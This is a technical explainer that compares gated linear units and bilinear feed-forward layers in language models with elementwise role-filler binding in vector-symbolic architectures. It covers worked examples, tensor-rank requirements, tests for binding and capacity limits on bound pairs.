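# Gated linear units and bilinear MLP layers as elementwise binding of roles and fillers

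## What is binding, and what does a gated layer compute?

A gated linear unit is a neural-network layer that computes two linear projections of the same input vector and multiplies them element by element, usually after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Most current language models build their feed-forward layers this way. Elementwise multiplication has an older, separate use in cognitive modelling, in vector-symbolic architectures (VSAs), which represent symbols as long vectors and build structures out of them. Some VSAs multiply two vectors elementwise to record that two things belong together, such as "dog" and the subject of a sentence, or red and the colour of an object. This operation is called binding. The comparison is cleanest for the bilinear layer, a gated linear unit without the nonlinear function, because all its other operations are linear maps before and after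 the product.

### Who bites whom

Suppose every word has its own vector. The simplest way to represent "dog bites man" is to add the three vectors, dog + bites + man. The sum preserves which words occur, since its dot product with each of them is large and its dot product with an unrelated word is close to zero. But addition ignores order, so "man bites dog" produces the same vector. Likewise, adding the vectors for red, square, blue and circle gives the same sum for a red square next to a blue circle as for a blue square next to a red circle.

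Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) discuss this failure under its traditional name, the "superposition catastrophe", in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*. Because (a + b) + (c + d) equals (a + c) + (b + d), the grouping is lost. Language needs many such groupings. In *Vector Symbolic Architectures Answer Jackendoff's Challenges for Cognitive Neuroscience*, Gayler counted roughly 130 elements and 160 relations between them in the linguist Ray Jackendoff's analysis of the sentence "The little star's beside a big star".

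The remedy is to give each slot in the structure a vector too. A role is a slot, such as "agent" (the one who bites) or "patient" (the one who gets bitten), and a filler is the item that occupies it. Binding combines a role vector and a filler vector into one vector for the pair. Bundling adds several vectors so that one vector represents the set of them. "Dog bites man" then becomes

bind(agent, dog) + bind(action, bites) + bind(patient, man),

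and swapping the two nouns changes the result. Unbinding goes the other way: given the whole bundle and a role, it returns an approximate copy of that role's filler. The copy is noisy because the other pairs in the bundle leave a residue, which the literature calls crosstalk. A final step, clean-up, compares the noisy copy with a list of known vectors (the item memory) and picks the closest one.

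### From the tensor product to its diagonal

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed the tensor product as a binding operation. For a role r and a filler f with d entries each, it is the outer product, a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j is rᵢfⱼ. Multiplying each row i by rᵢ and summing the rows unbinds the filler. The result is (r·r) f, which equals f if r has length 1. When several such tables are added together, the same procedure recovers each filler without interference from the others if the roles are orthogonal. If the roles are only linearly independent, exact recovery is still possible with a separately computed set of unbinding vectors.

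Binding two vectors of length d this way takes d² numbers, and binding three takes d³, so with vectors of length 1,000 a pair needs a million numbers and a triple needs a billion. Gayler judged the method "thoroughly impractical" for this reason. Later VSAs all compress the table back into a vector of length d, but in different ways. Holographic Reduced Representations, a scheme by Tony Plate, sum the table along its wrapped-around diagonals. Gayler's own scheme, multiply-add-permute (MAP), amounts to keeping only the main diagonal, which gives the vector with entries rᵢfᵢ, the Hadamard product r ⊙ f.

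MAP binds by this product, bundles by ordinary addition, and has a third operation, permutation, which shuffles a vector's coordinates in a fixed way. Gayler first proposed MAP for vectors with real entries between −1 and 1, though most later work uses entries of +1 or −1, typically chosen at random. Kleyko, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Nanoscale Hardware*, list the algebraic properties of the product, four of which matter here.

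The elementwise product is commutative (r ⊙ f = f ⊙ r), so it does not indicate which factor was the role. That distinction depends entirely on how the designer uses the vectors. Where order matters, as in a sequence, the designer has to encode it with a permutation.

Elementwise multiplication distributes over addition (q ⊙ (a + b) = q ⊙ a + q ⊙ b), so a single multiplication can query a whole bundle at once. This property also creates an ambiguity that Gayler pointed out. Binding "little" to "star" and "red" to "star", then adding the results, gives (little + red) ⊙ star, which could describe two stars or a single little red one. He resolved this by describing each star with role-filler pairs and binding the whole description to a label, which he obtained by permuting the description.

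The product is unlike either input. For entries of +1 and −1, the dot product of r ⊙ f with r is the sum of rᵢ²fᵢ, which equals the sum of the entries of f and is near zero for a random f. So a bound pair looks like noise to anyone who lacks one of its two members. Adding r and f instead would give a vector similar to both. Two fillers bound to the same role stay as similar as they were before binding, because the dot product of r ⊙ f with r ⊙ g is exactly f·g. If "dog" resembles "wolf", then dog-as-agent resembles wolf-as-agent to the same degree.

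Finally, multiplying by r a second time recovers the filler. Because the entries of r are +1 or −1, rᵢ² = 1 and r ⊙ (r ⊙ f) = f, so MAP needs no separate unbinding operation. If some rᵢ were 0.5, multiplying twice would leave a quarter of fᵢ in that coordinate, and if rᵢ were zero, the coordinate would be lost. Self-inversion also means that any vector bound to itself gives the all-ones vector, whether it started as "dog" or as "man". Kleyko and colleagues recommend permuting one copy first to prevent this.

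### An example in eight dimensions

This example uses eight coordinates, which is too few for practical use but lets the reader follow the calculation by hand. The table shows dog bound to agent and man bound to patient. It leaves out the verb, which is the same in both versions of the sentence.

| Vector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| agent | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
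| patient | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| dog | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| man | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| agent ⊙ dog | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| patient ⊙ man | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| s = sum of the two pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| agent ⊙ s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | +2 |

To ask who the agent is, multiply s by agent. By distributivity and self-inversion,

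agent ⊙ s = dog + agent ⊙ patient ⊙ man.

The first term is the answer. The second is the crosstalk, which here is (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1). It cancels dog in the first five coordinates and reinforces it in the last three, producing the last row of the table. That row does not look much like dog, but its dot product with dog is 6 (8 from the true filler and −2 from the crosstalk), while its dot product with man is only 2. Clean-up therefore returns dog. Querying with patient gives 6 for man and 2 for dog, so clean-up returns man.

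Encoding "man bites dog" with the same four vectors gives the bundle (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, +2, −2, −2), and the agent query correctly gives 6 for man and 2 for dog. But the two sentences differ only in the eighth coordinate, and one flipped sign there would reverse the meaning. Longer vectors remove this fragility. A random vector of d +1s and −1s has a dot product of d with itself, while its dot product with another such vector varies around zero with a standard deviation of √d. For d = 8 that is a signal of 8 against noise of about 2.8; for d = 10,000 it is 10,000 against 100. Kleyko and colleagues give more than 1,000 coordinates as a rule of thumb. Each further pair in the bundle adds another crosstalk term, so vectors of any fixed length can hold only a limited number of pairs.

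### What a feed-forward layer does

A transformer, the network design behind today's language models, keeps a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). Interpretability researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output back to it. Attention layers move information between token positions, while feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, process each position separately. The elementwise product is used in the feed-forward layers.

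Let x be the vector that enters the feed-forward layer, with d entries. (Models rescale it first, a step that the formulas below leave out along with constant bias terms.) The original transformer's layer multiplies x by a matrix W with m rows, sets every negative result to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix D to return to width d:

D max(0, Wx).

Each row of W is a direction, and the matching entry of Wx measures how far x points along it. The ReLU function sets negative entries to zero. Each hidden unit therefore detects one direction and, when its entry is positive, adds one column of D, scaled by that entry, to the residual stream.

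A gated unit projects its input onto two directions and multiplies the results. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the gated linear unit (GLU) in a convolutional network. One projection passes through the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1 and so controls how much of the other projection gets through. The design was meant to help training. Earlier gates squashed both factors, which made gradients shrink as layers were added. Leaving one factor linear gives the gradient a path that avoids the squashing function.

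They also removed the sigmoid and called the result a bilinear layer, crediting the idea to a 2007 paper by Andriy Mnih and Geoffrey Hinton. On a benchmark of almost a billion words, a network with purely linear layers reached a perplexity of 115, and one with bilinear layers reached 61 (perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better). The elementwise product was the only nonlinear step in the bilinear layers, so it accounts for the whole improvement.

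*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020), a short paper from Google, introduced the transformer versions by trying different functions in the gate. In the table below, W is the gate projection, V is the up projection and D is the down projection. The third column shows a single hidden unit with a gate value of 2 and an up value of −3 (the ReLU unit has only the 2). The last column gives Shazeer's log-perplexity on held-out text after full pre-training.

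| Layer | Formula | Unit at 2 and −3 | Log-perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | D max(0, Wx) | 2 | 1.677 |
| GLU | D(σ(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) | −2.64 | 1.663 |
| SwiGLU | D(Swish(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) | −5.28 | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | D(GELU(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) | −5.86 | 1.633 |
| Bilinear | D((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)) | −6 | 1.648 |

Swish(z) is zσ(z), and GELU(z) is zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Both are close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is large and negative. SwiGLU and GEGLU units therefore act much like bilinear ones when the gate value is positive, but not when it is negative. With a gate value of −2 instead of 2, the bilinear unit gives 6 and the SwiGLU unit gives 0.72.

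SwiGLU and bilinear layers are also formally linked. Swish has a version with an adjustable steepness β, zσ(βz). *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), a theoretical paper on in-context learning, notes that this function is z/2 at β = 0. A SwiGLU layer at that setting is a bilinear layer with its output halved.

A gated layer has three matrices and the ReLU layer has two, so Shazeer cut the gated layers' hidden width m from 3,072 to 2,048, with d at 768, to give all the models the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation. The gains in the table are small in absolute terms, but most are clearly larger than the run-to-run variation, which was 0.01 or less in shorter repeated runs. Shazeer offered no explanation for why the product helps, attributing it to "divine benevolence". The binding interpretation is attractive partly because it would at least explain what the multiplication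 is for.

### Which models use gated layers

The gated layer is close to standard among open-weight models. *Prox* (2026), a paper on speeding up feed-forward layers, describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted variant and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as models that use it. Of the twelve models Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, those from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Yi families use SwiGLU, and the two Gemma 2 models use GEGLU. *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) also states that Google's Gemma family uses GEGLU.

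Recent large models fit the pattern. Upstage compared gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 part by part when designing its own model, and its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) identifies SiLU, another name for the Swish function inside SwiGLU, as common to all four. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) places among the leading open-weight models of June 2026, also uses SwiGLU. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its developers held the linear factor between −10 and 10 and capped the gate at 10 because extreme values had been destabilising training. No single product can therefore exceed 100 in size. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, updated in April 2026, also describes SwiGLU as having replaced GELU. A later entry in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* covers the base model of the open Marin project, dated 17 November 2026, which has hundreds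 of small SwiGLU layers side by side (a "mixture of experts") and uses only a few of them for each token.

The choice between gated and ungated layers is not entirely settled. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU, an ungated alternative, in a transformer variant that keeps its vectors at a fixed length. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, but its training loss was about 1% lower at the largest scale, and the gap grew with more computation. The paper estimates a net saving of 15–20% in pre-training and recommends SwiGLU as the default.

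### Two uses of one product

If we call Wx the role and Vx the filler, the hidden vector of a bilinear layer has the same formula as a bound pair in multiply-add-permute. Gayler described the machinery that binding would need as "a layer of connectionist units computing the elementwise product of the inputs", which also fairly describes the middle of a gated layer.

In MAP, however, a designer chooses the role and the filler as separate vectors with entries of +1 and −1, so that multiplying their product by either one recovers the other. In the layer, both factors come from the same x, their entries can be any real numbers, and D immediately mixes the products. Nobody assigns W to roles or V to fillers; training sets both matrices to whatever values improve the model's predictions. Training may still produce something like binding, with one projection picking out a role, the other picking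 out its filler, and later layers recovering the filler when needed. Or binding and gating may have little in common beyond elementwise multiplication.

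## Is the product in a bilinear layer the same operation as vector-symbolic binding?

The product in a bilinear layer can be the same operation as vector-symbolic binding. If the layer's input contains one role and one filler, and the weight matrix W ignores the filler while V ignores the role, then the layer multiplies role by filler just as multiply-add-permute (MAP) does. But a vector-symbolic architecture multiplies two vectors that arrive separately, while a bilinear layer multiplies two projections of a single vector, and most of the differences between the operations follow from this.

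### Four products instead of one

Suppose the vector at some token position is the sum of a role and a filler, x = r + f. Because W and V are linear, the product expands to

(Wx) ⊙ (Vx) = Wr ⊙ Vf + Wf ⊙ Vr + Wr ⊙ Vr + Wf ⊙ Vf.

A VSA would compute only Wr ⊙ Vf. Of the other terms, Wf ⊙ Vr binds the same two items the other way round, Wr ⊙ Vr depends only on the role, and Wf ⊙ Vf depends only on the filler. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, obtained the same four kinds of term by expanding the equations of a one-layer transformer with a bilinear feed-forward layer. There the two parts of x are the token's embedding and what the attention heads add to it, and each can be multiplied by either matrix. In a real model, these two parts would naturally provide a filler and a role. For example, the embedding could supply "dog" and attention could supply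 "agent".

If Wf = 0 for every filler f and Vr = 0 for every role r, only the term Wr ⊙ Vf remains. W must also map different roles to different vectors, and V must do the same for fillers. Such matrices exist whenever the roles and the fillers occupy subspaces with no direction in common. In the simplest case, the first half of x holds the role, the second half holds the filler, and each matrix reads one half. With r = (+1, −1) and f = (−1, −1), the input is (+1, −1, −1, −1) and the product is (−1, +1), which is r ⊙ f. The two subspaces have to share the d dimensions of the residual stream, which leaves fewer dimensions for each.

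This condition is sufficient but not necessary. If r and f are MAP vectors with entries of +1 and −1, and W and V are both the identity matrix, the layer squares each coordinate of r + f. The result is rᵢ² + fᵢ² + 2rᵢfᵢ = 2 + 2rᵢfᵢ, which is twice the bound pair plus a constant. This works because every entry squares to 1. With arbitrary real entries, the squared terms differ from item to item, so they no longer add a fixed constant.

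### Two pairs in one vector

Now let x be the sum agent + dog + patient + man, and give the layer ideal matrices, so that W returns only the roles and V only the fillers. The product is

(agent + patient) ⊙ (dog + man) = agent ⊙ dog + agent ⊙ man + patient ⊙ dog + patient ⊙ man.

Every role multiplies every filler, so L pairs in the sum produce L² products, of which only L are correct. Multiplying this result by agent gives dog and man with equal weight, plus noise, so clean-up cannot determine which is the correct filler.

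Better matrices would not help, because "Man bites dog" produces the same x, and any function gives the same output for the same input. This is the superposition catastrophe again, and multiplying after the sum cannot restore the pairing.

One VSA operation does multiply a vector by a transformed copy of itself. Gayler uses a permuted copy of a description as its label and binds the two, which is what a bilinear layer computes when W is a permutation and V is the identity. This also multiplies every term in the description by every term in the copy. Gayler wanted that because it ties all the pairs in the description together as one entity, and it does no harm because the pairs are already bound.

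The role-filler pairs must therefore be kept apart before a bilinear layer can bind them, and token position can do this. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, so if attention adds "agent" to the vector at the word "dog" and "patient" to the vector at "man", the layer receives one role and one filler at each position.

Separate subspaces within one position can also bind fillers to roles. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) describes an old scheme that stores the ordered pair (a, b) as Aa + Bb, where A and B are fixed matrices that each define a slot. If A and B are random orthogonal matrices and the feature vectors are nearly orthogonal to each other, dot products with the transformed features can recover the contents of both slots. The error is larger than for a single item because one vector now holds twice as many features. Attention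 does something similar, since each head applies its own output matrix to the information it moves. The analogy is loose because those matrices have low rank and the slots of different heads are not guaranteed to be close to orthogonal.

If attention writes the agent and the patient into separate slots through different matrices, the choice of matrix already records who did what, and no elementwise product is needed to bind them to their roles. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2025) places the whole binding mechanism in attention, with keys as roles and values as fillers, and treats feed-forward layers as a nonlinear re-encoding of the result. The proposal is conceptual, and its "binding" is a different operation from MAP's. An attention weight is a single number that scales a whole value vector, so it selects a filler without multiplying each of its coordinates by the matching coordinate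 of a role vector.

Addition is enough to bind a single role r to a single filler f. Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, note that subtracting r from r + f returns f exactly, although addition deteriorates quickly as a binding method with more pairs. The product becomes useful when a later step collects several pairs in one vector, as when an attention head reads from both "dog" and "man". The sum agent ⊙ dog + patient ⊙ man preserves which role goes with which filler, while (agent + dog) + (patient + man) does not. If gated layers bind in the VSA sense, the benefit should appear where later components combine their outputs.

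### Which factor came first

MAP's product is commutative, so MAP has to permute one factor when order matters. *A Walsh Hadamard Derived Linear Vector Symbolic Architecture* (Alam, Oberle and colleagues, 2024) compares binding schemes, most of which are also commutative. The exception, vector-derived transformation binding, turns one vector into a matrix and multiplies the other vector by it.

Distinct matrices W and V can replace the permutation that MAP uses to make binding depend on order. For two separate inputs a and b, (Wa) ⊙ (Vb) generally differs from (Wb) ⊙ (Va). MAP's method is the special case in which W is a permutation and V is the identity. For example, if W swaps the two coordinates, a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 4), then (Wa) ⊙ (Vb) = (2, 1) ⊙ (3, 4) = (6, 4), while exchanging a and b gives (4, 3) ⊙ (1, 2) = (4, 6).

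If the input is the plain sum of both items, however, the output contains the products for both orders. With x = a + b = (4, 6), the layer computes (6, 4) ⊙ (4, 6) = (24, 24). This is the sum of the products for the two orders, (6, 4) and (4, 6), and the two self-products, so it is the same whichever item came first. To preserve the order, the input must put a and b in separate slots, Aa + Bb, with W acting only on the first slot and V only on the second. The combined maps WA and VB must also differ, because if both equal some matrix M, the output is Ma ⊙ Mb, which stays the same when a and b are exchanged.

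The labels "role matrix" and "filler matrix" are partly arbitrary, because swapping W and V leaves the output of a bilinear layer unchanged, and so does swapping their rows for a single hidden unit. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms et al., 2024) notes that only the symmetric part of the interaction between two input directions affects the output. Training therefore does not favor putting all the roles in W, and a search for role-filler multiplication needs to check each hidden unit separately and accept either order. In SwiGLU and GEGLU, only one of the two projections passes through the nonlinearity, so the two are not interchangeable.

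### One tensor for all quadratic bindings

Hiratani and Sompolinsky give a formula that covers all the bindings discussed so far except plain addition. Let a and b be the two vectors to bind, and c the result. Each entry of c is a weighted sum of all the products of one entry of a with one entry of b:

cₖ = Σᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼₖ aᵢ bⱼ.

P is a third-order tensor, or three-way table of numbers, that defines the binding. Adding the c vectors of several pairs bundles them. Unbinding has the same form, but uses its own tensor to multiply c by the known member of the pair.

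A bilinear layer with two separate inputs fits this formula. Hidden unit h computes (Σᵢ Wₕᵢaᵢ)(Σⱼ Vₕⱼbⱼ), and D adds the m hidden units with weights Dₖₕ. Collecting the coefficients of aᵢbⱼ gives

Pᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Wₕᵢ Vₕⱼ Dₖₕ, with h running from 1 to m.

Each hidden unit contributes one three-way table whose entries are products of three numbers, one from each matrix. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of such tables that add up to it. A layer with m hidden units is therefore a quadratic binding of rank at most m, and any quadratic binding of rank m can be computed by a layer with m hidden units. If the layer has a single input x, a and b must lie in separate subspaces of the input space.

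Kim, On and colleagues (2016), in *Hadamard Product for Low-rank Bilinear Pooling*, arrived at the same factorisation while looking for a way to combine a question vector with image features. The full outer product would have been too large, so they factored the weight tensor into three matrices joined by an elementwise product. Their network had two separate inputs, so it had none of the unwanted self-products. On a benchmark of questions about images, it scored 65.1% with 51.9 million parameters, while a rival that compressed the outer product by convolution scored 64.2% with 69.2 million.

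How wide must the layer be to reproduce each VSA binding? Let the role and the filler have d entries each.

| Binding | Pᵢⱼₖ is nonzero when | Hidden units needed | For d = 384 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAP | i = j = k | d | 384 |
| Circular convolution | i + j = k, wrapping around at d | about 1.5d | 575 |
| Tensor product | k is the cell in row i, column j | d² | 147,456 |

For MAP, all three matrices can be the identity, which takes d hidden units. This is the minimum, because summing P over k gives the d-by-d identity matrix, which has rank d, and each hidden unit can add at most 1 to that rank.

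Circular convolution, the binding operation in Holographic Reduced Representations, combines d products in each entry of its result. The Fourier transform turns it into an elementwise product, so a bilinear layer can transform both vectors, multiply them entry by entry, and transform back. W and V are then both the Fourier matrix, D is its inverse, and d hidden units suffice if they can hold complex numbers. Ordinary network weights are real, so each complex product has to be built from real ones. Three are enough, since the product of p + iq and s + it can be found by adding and subtracting ps, qt and (p + q)(s + t). For real inputs the complex entries come in conjugate pairs, so only about d/2 complex products are needed. For even d, the total is 1.5d − 1 real hidden units.

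The tensor product needs one hidden unit for every rᵢfⱼ. These d² products are linearly independent, so fewer units cannot generate them all.

Shazeer's gated layers had a residual width of 768 and 2,048 hidden units. If half of the residual stream held the role and half the filler, each would have 384 entries, and the layer would be wide enough for MAP or circular convolution but too narrow for the tensor product. D also has to return the result to 768 numbers, so the largest complete table of products that fits is 27 by 27. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) treats returning the result to the original space as part of binding, so D does not rule out comparing the layer to a binding operator.

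Vector width alone does not show which of these bindings a trained model uses. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that all the major VSAs are tensor products followed by a suitable linear map. They fit role-filler structures of this general form to the internal vectors of language models, and acknowledge that a good fit does not show which binding a model uses. An earlier study, *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), tried elementwise binding when fitting networks that process digit sequences. With role and filler vectors of 20 entries, elementwise binding failed where the tensor product worked, but with 60 entries it did about as well. Finding roles and fillers in a model's vectors therefore does not by itself show that an elementwise product combined them.

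### Four tests for binding

The formula can hold without any binding, so a claim that a gated layer binds needs further evidence. The definitions of binding and unbinding suggest four tests.

1. Separate reading: in the hidden units concerned, one projection responds to the role and the other to the filler.
2. Preserved identity: the layer's output still shows which filler it was.
3. Reuse: one role direction works with many fillers, including fillers it has not met before.
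4. Later use: a later component recovers the filler by using the role, and an intervention on the model's internal vectors confirms it.

A hidden unit can pass the test of separate reading without performing binding. In a unit that detects "not" together with "bad", for example, one projection measures how strongly "not" is present, the other measures "bad", and their product is large only if both are present. This conjunction is useful to the model, but it is different from binding. Pearce and colleagues found a circuit of this kind in a small bilinear language model, where negation combined with negative sentiment makes positive words more likely.

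The difference shows if the role is held fixed. The layer is then a linear map from fillers to outputs, with the matrix

Mᵣ = D diag(Wr) V,

where diag(Wr) has the entries of Wr on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With a single hidden unit, this matrix has rank 1. Whatever the filler, the output points along the same column of D, and only its size changes. If the unit's filler projection responds to negative words in general, "bad", "sad" and "awful" all push the output in that direction. The size is no substitute for identity, since a weakly present "awful" can produce the same number as a strongly present "bad". For fillers that span k dimensions, Mᵣ needs rank k to keep them all distinct, which takes at least k hidden units with a nonzero role factor. In MAP every entry of the role is +1 or −1, so the role never switches a coordinate off and Mᵣ has full rank.

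The "not"-and-"bad" unit also can't be reused for "not green", which would need another unit because the filler projection of "green" is near zero. A later layer can respond to the fact that something bad was negated, but it can't unbind the output by multiplying it by "not" again to recover the filler word.

A large bank of such detectors, with one unit for every combination of role and word, would preserve the identity of the filler, because it would be clear which unit had fired. But ten roles and 50,000 words would require 500,000 units, and a new word would have no unit. If the units for "agent" instead share one role direction and their filler projections jointly cover the filler space, the bank can handle a new word without a new unit. Whether a set of conjunctions amounts to binding therefore depends on whether the role generalises to new words.

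McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks store a combination, such as the letter C in third position, as an indivisible unit. They fitted their role-filler approximation to a network's vectors while withholding certain combinations, then tested it on those combinations. If the network stored each combination as a unit, the approximation could place the unfamiliar items only by chance. With n items, it would be right at most once in n! attempts, or one in six for three items. It did much better than that for almost all the networks they examined.

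They also intervened on gpt-oss, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. In one edit, they subtracted the fitted vector for "polite" as an adjective of the object and added the one for "polite" as an adjective of the subject. This was meant to make the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, to both roles and fillers, the model gave the intended answer about 90% of the time.

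Inexact recovery of the filler can still count as later use. The entries of a trained Wr will rarely be +1 or −1, so multiplying by the role twice returns each filler coordinate with the right sign but scaled by a different amount. Alam and colleagues avoid this uneven scaling by dividing by the role instead, using vectors whose entries stay away from zero. A bilinear layer cannot divide, but an unevenly scaled copy may be enough for a later layer that only has to pick the closest known filler.

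The harder requirement is to tie the recovery to a particular gated layer. McCoy and colleagues edited vectors at many token positions and layers at once, so their results don't show whether attention or the feed-forward layers did the binding. To attribute the binding to a gated layer, an experimenter would have to change the role or the filler in that layer's output alone and show that later components then retrieve a different filler.

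## How many bound pairs can one vector hold?

If the vectors are random, the number of bound pairs that one vector can hold grows in proportion to its number of coordinates, N. N is the hidden width m inside a gated layer and the residual width d after the layer has written its output. This limit applies to pairs that share one activation vector at the same time. Facts stored in the layer's weights are counted differently.

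### Signal and crosstalk

Take L roles and L fillers, all with random entries of +1 and −1, and add up the pairs:

c = r₁ ⊙ f₁ + r₂ ⊙ f₂ + … + r_L ⊙ f_L.

Multiplying c by r₁ gives f₁ plus L − 1 crosstalk terms of the form r₁ ⊙ rⱼ ⊙ fⱼ, each of which is again a random vector of +1s and −1s. Clean-up scores every candidate filler by its dot product with this result. The right filler scores N on average. A wrong candidate scores zero on average, but its score is a sum of L dot products between random vectors, each with a standard deviation of √N, so the total has a standard deviation of √(LN). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

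s = N / √(LN) = √(N/L).

In *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018) call s the sensitivity. They derived the formula for sequences, where a fixed permutation, applied once per time step, replaces the role vectors. The same formula fitted their simulations of several other schemes, including circular convolution, elementwise multiplication of complex numbers and multiplication by random orthogonal matrices.

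To turn s into an error rate, let K be the number of candidates in the dictionary. Clean-up succeeds if the right filler outscores all K − 1 others. Measure every score in units of the noise. The right filler then scores s + h, where h is a random deviation from a standard normal distribution, and each rival stays below that value with probability Φ(h + s). Treating the rivals as independent and averaging over h gives

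P(correct) = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + s)^(K−1) dh,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ its cumulative distribution. The table applies the formula to a vector with N = 4,096. The three dictionaries correspond roughly to an alphabet, a small vocabulary and the vocabulary of a language.

| Pairs L | Sensitivity s | K = 27 | K = 1,000 | K = 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 16 | ~100% | ~100% | ~100% |
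| 64 | 8 | >99.99% | >99.99% | 99.98% |
| 256 | 4 | 96% | 76% | 41% |
| 1,024 | 2 | 51% | 12% | 1.5% |

With 64 pairs, retrieval is almost perfect even from the largest dictionary. With 256 pairs, accuracy depends heavily on the number of candidates. With 1,024 pairs, retrieval usually fails, although 12% accuracy is still 120 times better than chance.

For small error rates ε, Frady and colleagues simplify the integral to s² = 4 ln((K − 1)/(2ε)), which gives

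L = N / (4 ln((K − 1)/(2ε))).

For N = 4,096 and an error of 1%, this allows about 95 pairs with 1,000 candidates and about 70 with 50,000. Making the dictionary fifty times larger reduces the number of pairs by only about a quarter, while doubling the number of pairs requires a vector twice as long. The approximation overestimates the error. For 95 pairs and 1,000 candidates, the full integral gives about 0.1% rather than 1%.

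Whether 1,024 pairs are too many depends on the purpose. With 27 candidates, each retrieval from a vector with 256 pairs succeeds 96% of the time and yields about 4.3 bits, for a total of about 1,110 bits. With 1,024 pairs, each retrieval succeeds 51% of the time and yields only about 1.4 bits, but the total rises to about 1,480. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (Frady, Kleyko and Sommer, 2017) puts the maximum at about half a bit per coordinate. Plate's earlier analysis, which assumed nearly error-free retrieval, guaranteed only 0.16. Finding the agent of a sentence requires nearly error-free retrieval, so the higher figure is of little use for a language model that must do this.

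The theory also accounts for sign noise and empty roles. If noise flips a fraction p of the signs in the vector, s becomes √(N(1 − 2p)²/(L + 2p)), so with 64 pairs, flipping 10% of the signs lowers s from 8 to 6.4. Querying an empty role, meaning one that is not in the bundle, returns pure noise, but clean-up still returns the highest-scoring candidate. With 64 pairs and 50,000 candidates, that score is typically about 2,200, compared with 4,096 for a real filler. A threshold between the two can reject most empty roles, but it will occasionally miss a real filler.

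### Guarantees for multiply-add-permute

The integral assumes that scores follow a normal distribution, which is an approximation for finite N. *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang, 2023) proves bounds without that assumption. Each bound gives a length N that is enough for a particular task to succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they show how N must grow but don't give a specific length.

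| Task | Sufficient N grows as |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate the size of a set of unbound items, within a fraction ε | log(1/δ)/ε² |
| Decide for each of K items whether it is in a set of L | L log(K/δ) |
| Estimate the number of pairs in a bundle of L bound pairs, within a fraction ε | log³(L/(εδ))/ε² |
| Decide whether a given role-filler pair is in a bundle whose entries have been rounded to +1 or −1 | L log(K/δ) |

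The third row is their main theorem on bundles of bindings. It guarantees that the squared length of the bundle, divided by N, is within a fraction ε of L, the number of pairs. The required N barely grows with L. The theorem also implies a guarantee about dot products, because 2a·b equals the squared length of a + b minus the squared lengths of a and b. The dot product of two bundles, divided by N, therefore estimates how many pairs they have in common, with an error of up to ε√(L₁L₂).

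Testing whether a given pair is in a bundle of L requires an error below one half, so ε must shrink like 1/√L. Since the bound contains 1/ε², N must grow in proportion to L, ignoring logarithms. This agrees with the sensitivity formula.

Such a membership test is also equivalent to unbinding. For any candidate g, the dot product (r₁ ⊙ g)·c equals g·(r₁ ⊙ c), since both sum the same products of three numbers. Testing every word as the agent ("is agent-dog in the bundle?") gives the same scores as unbinding with "agent" and comparing the result with every word.

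The logarithm is cubed because bound pairs can depend on one another. For sign vectors a, b and c, (a ⊙ b) ⊙ (b ⊙ c) = a ⊙ c, so the first two pairs determine the third. Clarkson and colleagues track these dependences with a graph that has one vertex per item and one edge per pair. For bindings of k items, the logarithm's power rises to k + 1 and a constant factor grows faster than exponentially in k. Deeply nested bindings may therefore need much longer vectors, though an upper bound alone does not prove that they do.

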